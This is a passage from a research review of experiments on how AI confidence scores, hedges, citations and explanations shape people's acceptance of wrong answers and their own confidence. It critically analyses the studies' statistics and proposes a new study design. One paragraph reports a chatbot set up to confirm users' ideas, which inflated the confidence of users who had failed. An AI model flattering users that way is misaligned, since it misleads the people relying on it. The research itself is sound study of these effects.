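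Explanations and sources did interact significantly in participants' self-reports. Each raised confidence, but together they raised it by less than the sum of their separate effects. Ratings of how well the answer was justified showed the same pattern, but the scale made an additive result impossible. The average rating was 2.58 with neither feature, 5.52 with an explanation alone and 4.45 with sources alone. Adding the two gains would give 7.39 on a scale that ends at 7, and the actual average with both was 5.99. Cues can therefore look redundant because of the scale's upper limit, which is a reason to measure behaviour as well as ratings.

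People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. With sources only, they answered 73% of questions correctly when the AI was right and 32% when it was wrong, but their confidence was almost the same (5.50 and 5.43).

### A pilot with hedges and citations

*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) reports a pilot in which six people answered trivia questions with an AI. Half of the AI's answers began with "I'm not sure", and all of them had a citation that either supported the answer or led to an unrelated page. Participants could open the citation but not search elsewhere.

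The six participants opened the citation for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of plain ones. In the 404-person hedging experiment, by contrast, hedges did not increase link clicks. One or two of the six could have produced much of the gap between hedged and plain answers. Participants also had little to do except accept the answer or press a "View Source" button, which may have encouraged them to press it.

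| | Plain answers accepted | Hedged answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Matching citation | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Unrelated citation | 60.0% | 50.0% |

Sohn and colleagues report an interaction between hedging and citation type. The hedge lowered acceptance by 10.0 points with unrelated citations and by 6.7 points with matching ones. Each percentage is based on 60 answers, so the difference between the two drops is two answers. Sohn and colleagues report no significance test for the interaction.

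The results are also hard to reconcile. When people opened an unrelated citation, they accepted only 16% of the answers. For the overall rates in the table to be right, they must have accepted about 99% of answers with unopened unrelated citations, but only about 62% of answers with unopened matching citations. People shouldn't be able to tell the two kinds of citation apart so well without opening them, let alone prefer the unrelated ones.

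An answer with an unrelated citation can still be correct. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, but Sohn and colleagues report acceptance only by type of citation, not by whether the answer was correct. Someone who rejected a correct answer because its citation was unrelated would therefore seem to be relying on the AI appropriately. The pilot is useful for planning a larger study, but it doesn't establish that hedges and citations work well together.

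What people use to check a hedged answer may also matter. *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) compared two ways of checking an AI's output in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. People who used the AI's own explanations reported less trust and reliance than people who checked information sources, but found the process more seamless. Reading an explanation that comes with an answer differs from using one to check it, so this result doesn't contradict the higher acceptance of explained answers in the Theta experiment. Lower trust would be an improvement only if people had trusted the AI too much.

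### A safety bundle for older adults

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, tested two cues together but neither one separately. They randomly assigned 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over to see screenshots of a chatbot with or without the cues. One was a row of generic source labels, such as "authoritative source A". The other was a short note that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for the reader, with advice to check authoritative sources and consult professionals where appropriate. Participants saw one answer about a service or travel decision and one about sleep and tiredness.

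| | Plain screenshots | With the bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to verify (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72* |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20* |
| Opened a panel of source information | 27% | 42% |

An asterisk marks a significant difference after adjustment for factors such as education and digital literacy. The bundle increased people's intention to verify by about 0.3 points. But it included advice to verify, so some people may have repeated that advice without planning to follow it. The rise in the share who opened the panel was not significant after adjustment (p = 0.07). The panel contained a short neutral text, so Yu and colleagues treat opening it as a sign of curiosity rather than real verification.

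They also report better "trust calibration", but they measured it only as the intention to rely minus the intention to verify, each on a standardised scale. Someone who planned to check everything and rely on nothing would get the best possible score, however accurate the AI was. The answers were deliberately cautious and contained no errors, so the study could not show whether the combined cues helped people reject wrong answers.

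The labels and the note may have worked against each other. Several people in the Theta experiment wrote that the presence of sources made an answer more credible. The labels in the bundle could have had the same effect while the note made people more cautious, in which case the note alone would have made them more cautious than the bundle did. The labels could instead have reminded people that sources exist. Distinguishing these explanations would require separate groups that saw only the labels or only the note.

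### When cues conflict

A low confidence score often appears beside a fluent, assertive answer, because chatbots rarely hedge. Which cue a user should follow depends on how well each predicts accuracy. If an AI answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and low scores appear on 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, then 14 right and 18 wrong answers have low scores. An answer with a low score therefore has a 44% chance of being right.

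If the AI also hedges 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, independently of the score, an unhedged answer with a low score has a 61% chance of being right. The assertive wording is then evidence that the answer is right, and the user should give it some weight. If the chatbot never hedges, the wording adds no information and the chance stays at 44%.

A low confidence score alone means a 44% chance that the answer is right, and an independent hedge would lower that to 21%. But if the interface adds a hedge to every answer with a low score, the chance is still 44%, and a user who counts the hedge as a second warning will be too suspicious of the answer.

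There is little evidence on which cue people follow. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, people used 63% of verdicts with high certainty (above 50%) but still used 47% of those with low certainty. Among the low-certainty verdicts, they used 50% of those with an explanation and 44% of those without. The experiment found no significant interaction between explanation and certainty, so people seem to have responded to the percentage even when an explanation came with it.

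Part of the 16-point gap between high and low certainty may come from differences between the claims. The percentages came from the model, so high and low ones belonged to different claims, and there were only eight claims. Participants cited the percentage as a basis for their decisions 31% of the time, less often than the documents (68%) or the explanation (52%).

Some percentages must also have been confusing. The AI correctly judged as false a claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it, but gave its certainty as 31%. Someone who read this as the chance that "false" was right would conclude that the claim was probably true. The researchers had calculated the figure from the entropy of the model's verdict, so it wasn't the probability that the verdict was right.

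The overall score had less influence in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, where people who saw it accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no score. The score may have been harder to understand, but no study has compared the two displays on the same answers.

*Why we believe chatbots* argues that people take fluent, coherent and responsive text as a sign of competence and then examine it less closely. If so, a low confidence score would have to overcome the impression the answer has already made. The effect of long explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment fits this idea, but neither paper directly tested how people respond to a fluent answer shown with a low score.

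An AI's explanation can also contradict itself, as three of the 12 wrong explanations did in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in the AI's text and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

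## Why people can feel able to judge an AI and still follow its wrong answers

In Warren and colleagues' survey, about 95% of American chatbot users were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's responses. Yet in several experiments, people accepted half or more of an AI's wrong answers. Five explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | How it would work | What it predicts |
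|---|---|---|
| Readiness to agree | The cue reassures people in general | They accept more answers, right and wrong alike |
| Confident errors | The cue is high on some of the wrong answers | They accept mainly the wrong answers with high scores |
| Substitute for checking | People treat the cue as a check | They look at fewer outside sources and miss errors as a result |
| Borrowed confidence | People's confidence drifts towards the AI's | They feel surer when the AI displays more confidence, whether or not they are right |
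| Measurement artefact | Weak scales, small samples or mixed studies create the gap | The gap shrinks when one good study measures both feelings and behaviour |

### Readiness to agree

A reassuring cue would lower people's threshold for accepting an answer (*c*) without changing how well they tell right answers from wrong ones (*d′*). The shaded words tested by Villavicencio and colleagues fit this pattern, since they raised agreement without consistently raising *d′*. Benk and Miller also found a lower threshold among people who saw an AI's recommendations. But first-person hedges and the highlights on admission test questions made people more reluctant to agree, so this explanation can apply only to some cues.

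The largest shift in people's willingness to commit to an answer comes from a study without any confidence cues. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

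In the first two experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could ask it. In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, without AI | Right answers, with AI |
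|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI gave fewer right answers than people without it, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. When money was at stake, they asked the AI less often and answered more accurately. But in the second experiment, people with both the AI and money at stake still got about 81% of the questions wrong, which works out to a loss of around 6 cents per question, whereas saying "I don't know" every time would have cost them nothing.

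The second experiment also recorded confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When people had no AI and no money at stake, their average confidence was 30 and they were right 28% of the time, so on average they judged their own accuracy well. With the AI, their average confidence was 76, but they were right 10% of the time.

This study tested access to advice, not confidence cues. It also can't show whether people became worse at telling good advice from bad, because almost all the advice was bad. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right about films is sensible to follow it. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

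In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI answers with little scrutiny. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and secretly varied the AI's accuracy. According to a summary by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted an AI that made errors became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure removed this pattern.

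### Confident errors

People may also follow wrong answers because they use the confidence cue as intended. Suppose an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and labels 72 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones "high confidence". A user who accepts every answer labelled "high confidence" and rejects the rest is right to trust the label, since 90% of those answers are correct, but will still accept 40% of the wrong answers. The user's errors come from the label, and they can still tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with a *d′* (a measure of that ability) of 1.53.

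Fregosi and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, because people abandoned far more right answers when wrong advice came with a "high" label than with a "low" one. But in Kim and colleagues' study, participants still gave the AI's wrong answer about half the time when it began with a hedge. A better score would therefore prevent some of these errors but not all.

A wrong answer without any cue can also seem confident. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven preregistered experiments with 52 to 113 participants each after exclusions. In most of them, participants watched a person and an AI make a series of choices and rated how confident each seemed, from 0 to 100. Both sets of choices and response times came from the same data or formulas, so the person and the AI performed equally well.

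| Task | How the researchers presented the AI | Confidence attributed to the AI | Confidence attributed to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a faint pattern | A robot with human response times | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Finding a faint pattern | A robot with fast, regular response times | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Finding a faint pattern | A computer algorithm, with no picture | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | A computer algorithm | 63.2 | 59.1 |
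| Naming the emotion on a face | A computer algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The AI seemed significantly more confident in every task except the one about emotions. In the third row, the two differed only in name: "computer algorithm" or "another participant".

To find out why, Colombatto and Fleming had participants watch two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both algorithms were then right 65% of the time, but participants still rated the one that had been more accurate as more confident (58.9 against 55.1). People seem to infer confidence partly from what they already believe about a system's accuracy. In the earlier experiments, the difference in rated confidence between the AI and the person shrank as participants saw more of the choices each made, though it didn't disappear.

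Another of the experiments measured behaviour by having participants make a choice, see advice and then decide whether to change their mind. They switched more often when the advice came from an algorithm than from a person, but the paper's figures for switching are inconsistent, so the size of the difference is unclear.

An answer with no cue is therefore not neutral, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that people relied on plain openings about as often as on openings that claimed certainty. The evidence is less direct for chatbots, because the AI in these experiments was a robot or an algorithm that made simple choices and wrote no text. The gap was also only four points in the general knowledge task, the one closest to what people ask a chatbot. Because the AI never displayed its confidence, the experiments can't show whether a low confidence score would correct the impression.

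### A substitute for checking

If people treat a cue as a check on the answer, they may feel better informed while doing less to find errors. Some people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought a percentage meant that the AI had already verified its answer. In the medical experiment, scores for each step of an argument led people to click fewer links and search the web less.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, looked for a similar effect from advice alone. Participants planned events such as a camping trip, and some could see a plan written by ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly removed important steps from these plans to see whether people would notice.

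In the first experiment, 200 people chose whether to see the AI's plan, which was missing a step. The step appeared in 15% of the plans by people who asked to see the AI's plan and 30% of the plans by people who didn't. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to see AI plans or work alone. Those who saw the AI plans included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for those who worked alone. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that people didn't check the AI's plans thoroughly.

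But people who worked alone had no AI plan to check. They had to think through the whole event, while people who saw an AI plan could start from a text that looked complete, so the difference may reflect how people plan rather than how carefully they check. The AI's plans also helped overall. In the second experiment, people who saw them covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for people who worked alone.

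The main weakness of this explanation is that less checking hasn't clearly led to more errors. The step scores did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, and neither did the explanations that reduced checking in the experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues. Perhaps many of the skipped checks would not have changed people's minds.

### Confidence that drifts towards the AI's

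People who work together tend to become similarly confident. In a 2025 experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether people's confidence also becomes similar to an AI's. The 270 participants, all in the United States, judged whether people in census records earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 records alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. For each record, they gave a prediction and their confidence in it, from 51% to 100%.

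The AI was right on 32 of its 40 records (80%) and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was close to well calibrated. Participants working alone were right 64% of the time. For each record, they gave their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's.

There were six groups of 45 people. In two groups, the AI gave advice and the participant made the final decision. In two others, the decision automatically went to whichever was more confident, the AI or the participant. In the last two, the AI decided and the participant only watched. One group in each pair learned the right answer after every record.

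Li and colleagues measured the gap between each participant's average confidence and the AI's 80.4%. The table shows how much this gap had narrowed since the first block, in standard deviations.

| | While working with the AI | Afterwards, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Without feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| With feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

The shift in people's confidence was small to moderate, and much of it remained over the next 40 records, after the AI was removed. Feedback weakened the shift, presumably because people could see how often they were wrong. The AI's role made no significant difference, so even people who only watched the AI decide became closer to it in confidence.

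This made calibration worse for most participants. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to 80% took them further from their real accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so the same shift improved their calibration. The remaining 44 were underconfident, and their calibration improved as long as they didn't move too far.

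In the first block, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). The correlation was 0.06 with the AI and 0.03 afterwards, and neither differed significantly from zero. Li and colleagues treat this as a sign of poorer calibration, but they don't report testing whether the drop was significant, and the initial correlation was already weak.

The experiment had no group that judged all 120 records without an AI, and everyone saw the same average confidence. People who give unusually high or low ratings in one block tend to give less extreme ones in the next, which would narrow the gap even without an AI. This tendency would also make some very confident people less confident and some unconfident people more confident, a pattern that Li and colleagues cite as evidence of alignment. But it can't easily explain why the gap widened again, by 0.12 standard deviations,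 once the AI was gone.

### Does the drift make people follow wrong answers?

In the two groups where the AI gave advice, people's confidence in their final decisions was even closer to the AI's. The average gap was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for their first answers. The gap was smaller when they agreed with the AI in the end (3.3) than when they didn't (6.8). People who adopt an AI's answer thus seem to adopt some of its confidence too, which could explain why they feel sure of a wrong answer they have accepted.

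Poor calibration doesn't explain why people accept wrong advice. Among the 90 people in these groups, those with worse calibration abandoned fewer right answers after wrong advice (a correlation of −0.23). They also kept more wrong answers after right advice (0.34), and their final decisions were less accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that drift had made most of these people surer of their own answers, so they ignored the AI more. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites a similar result from *Knowing About Knowing*, in which people who overestimated their own ability took too little of the AI's advice.

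The effect may be different for chatbot users who start without an answer. The AI cannot raise their confidence in an answer they do not have, so they may just adopt its confidence in the answer they accept.

### Confidence that rises after any advice

An AI can also make people more confident without displaying a score. In a randomised experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, people who saw the AI's plans ended up more confident in the AI than people who worked alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Colombatto and colleagues also conclude that advice raised people's confidence in themselves, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among people who started with average confidence, those with and without advice finished equally confident in themselves (p = 0.999). Advice only weakened the link between people's confidence before and after the task, which could happen without an overall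 rise if it made unsure people more confident and sure people less so.

Neither kind of confidence carried over significantly to a later event that all participants planned alone. Li and colleagues did find a lasting shift, perhaps because their participants saw 40 confidence percentages, while those in this study saw two plans and no percentages.

People's confidence may rise because they give more weight to agreement than to disagreement. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with a talking AI, participants' confidence rose by 0.96 points when the AI agreed with them and fell by 0.09 when it disagreed. At those rates, an AI that was guessing and agreed with people half the time would still raise their confidence by about 0.4 points on average.

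People's confidence can rise whether or not the AI is right. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) had people classify news articles before and after seeing an AI's classification and explanation. Their confidence rose by 0.46 points when the AI's classification matched the reference label and by 0.45 when it didn't. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule with help from a chatbot. Among those who failed, confidence rose by 10.5 points if the chatbot was set up to confirm their ideas and fell by 15.8 points if it was set up to challenge them. Across all users, including those who found the rule, average confidence rose by 5.4 points with an ordinary chatbot and 9.5 points with the confirming one, a difference that was not significant.

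Explanations can have the same effect. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve up to 16 visual puzzles. They answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

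| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence by a small amount, 0.2 points, without improving their accuracy. Confidence might also have risen because people were looking at the same puzzle for the third time. No group took a third look without an explanation, so the two causes can't be separated.

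These results make it harder to show that a displayed confidence score makes people more confident themselves. If confidence rises after most kinds of advice, a study has to vary the score to isolate its effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* comes closer to this, because all its participants saw a certainty percentage with each verdict. They rated their confidence in their own decisions at 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.5 to 5.7 when it was low, depending on the type of explanation. But the high and low percentages appeared with different claims, and people may have found some claims easier than others.

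### Weak scales, small samples and mixed studies

The gap between feeling able to judge an AI and judging it correctly may partly come from how researchers study it. No published experiment seems to have varied a confidence cue and measured both whether people felt able to tell when the AI was right and how many of its wrong answers they accepted. The survey's 95% figure and the experiments' acceptance rates come from different people, systems and questions.

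The survey question is also broad. Someone who spots most of a chatbot's errors in everyday use may answer it truthfully and still miss half of the errors in an experiment with unusually hard questions. Other scales have similar names but measure different things, such as the two kinds of "trust calibration" reported by Rehman and by Yu and colleagues.

Two further experiments by Cohen and colleagues show how much the results depend on the task. In both, groups of 20 people each answered ten questions, and the AI was wrong on four. "Errors corrected" is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one.

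| | Puzzles: right AI answers accepted | Puzzles: errors corrected | Admission test: right AI answers accepted | Admission test: errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With probabilities for every option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, people corrected the fewest errors when they saw explanations and the most when they saw probabilities, though the differences among the four groups with AI support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). On the law school admission test, people who saw explanations did best, with an accuracy of 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer and 47.0% for those who saw probabilities.

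The results conflict on whether explanations create false confidence. The rise in confidence in the first puzzle experiment and the 16.2% in the second, taken together, would suggest that they do, but in the admission test, people who saw explanations rated them highly for clarity and also corrected the most errors. Each rate for corrected errors is based on only 80 decisions, from 20 people who each saw four wrong answers. The explanations and probabilities for the puzzles also came from different AI systems, so the errors may have been easier to spot in one group than in the other.

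Still, measurement problems can't explain everything. Marcoccia and colleagues recorded confidence and accuracy for the same 812 people, and the two moved far in opposite directions. Koch describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 people solved problems like those on the admission test. Using a language model raised their scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points. These studies show that people can misjudge their own answers when an AI helps them, but not that a confidence cue makes people feel better able to judge the AI.

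### An experiment that could separate the explanations

One experiment could test all five explanations if it varied how informative the scores are, how high they are and whether people can check. Every participant would read the same 30 chatbot answers, 20 right and 10 wrong. The researchers would randomly assign them to one of five displays:

- no scores
- informative scores with a high average, such as 80%, in which most right answers score higher than most wrong ones
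- informative scores in the same order but with a low average, such as 55%
- the high scores shuffled at random among the answers
- the low scores shuffled in the same way

Only half of the people with each display would be able to open sources and search the web. For each answer, participants would decide whether to accept it and estimate the chance that their decision was right. The researchers would log every page visited. Before and after the task, participants would answer a few questions without the AI and rate their confidence, to show whether any drift lasted. At the end, they would rate several statements such as "I can tell when this AI is right". People shown no scores would also estimate how confident the AI was, since Colombatto and Fleming give reason to think they would not assume a neutral value.

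| Explanation | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness to agree | People with scores accept more right and more wrong answers than people without them, and *d′* stays the same | They accept no more wrong answers |
| Confident errors | People accept mainly the wrong answers with high scores, and accept fewer wrong answers when the scores are informative | They accept wrong answers about equally often whatever the score |
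| Substitute for checking | People with scores open fewer sources, and accept more wrong answers only where checking is possible | Scores have the same effect when nobody can check |
| Borrowed confidence | High averages make people surer of their decisions than low averages do, whether or not the decisions are right | The average makes no difference to their confidence |
| Measurement artefact | People who feel better able to judge the AI also have a higher *d′* | Scores make people feel better able to judge the AI, but *d′* doesn't rise |

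The shuffled scores are needed because they have the same average as the informative ones but are unrelated to which answers are right. If both kinds raise perceived calibration equally, people are responding to the presence of a score and not to its quality. Varying the average would also address the main weakness of the income experiment, because any natural tendency for ratings to become less extreme would affect the high-average and low-average groups equally.

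The study would have to be large. If people's underlying rates of accepting wrong answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the researchers would need about 100 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%. To have the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference in a score's effect with and without checking, they would need about 200 people in each of the ten groups, or 2,000 in all.
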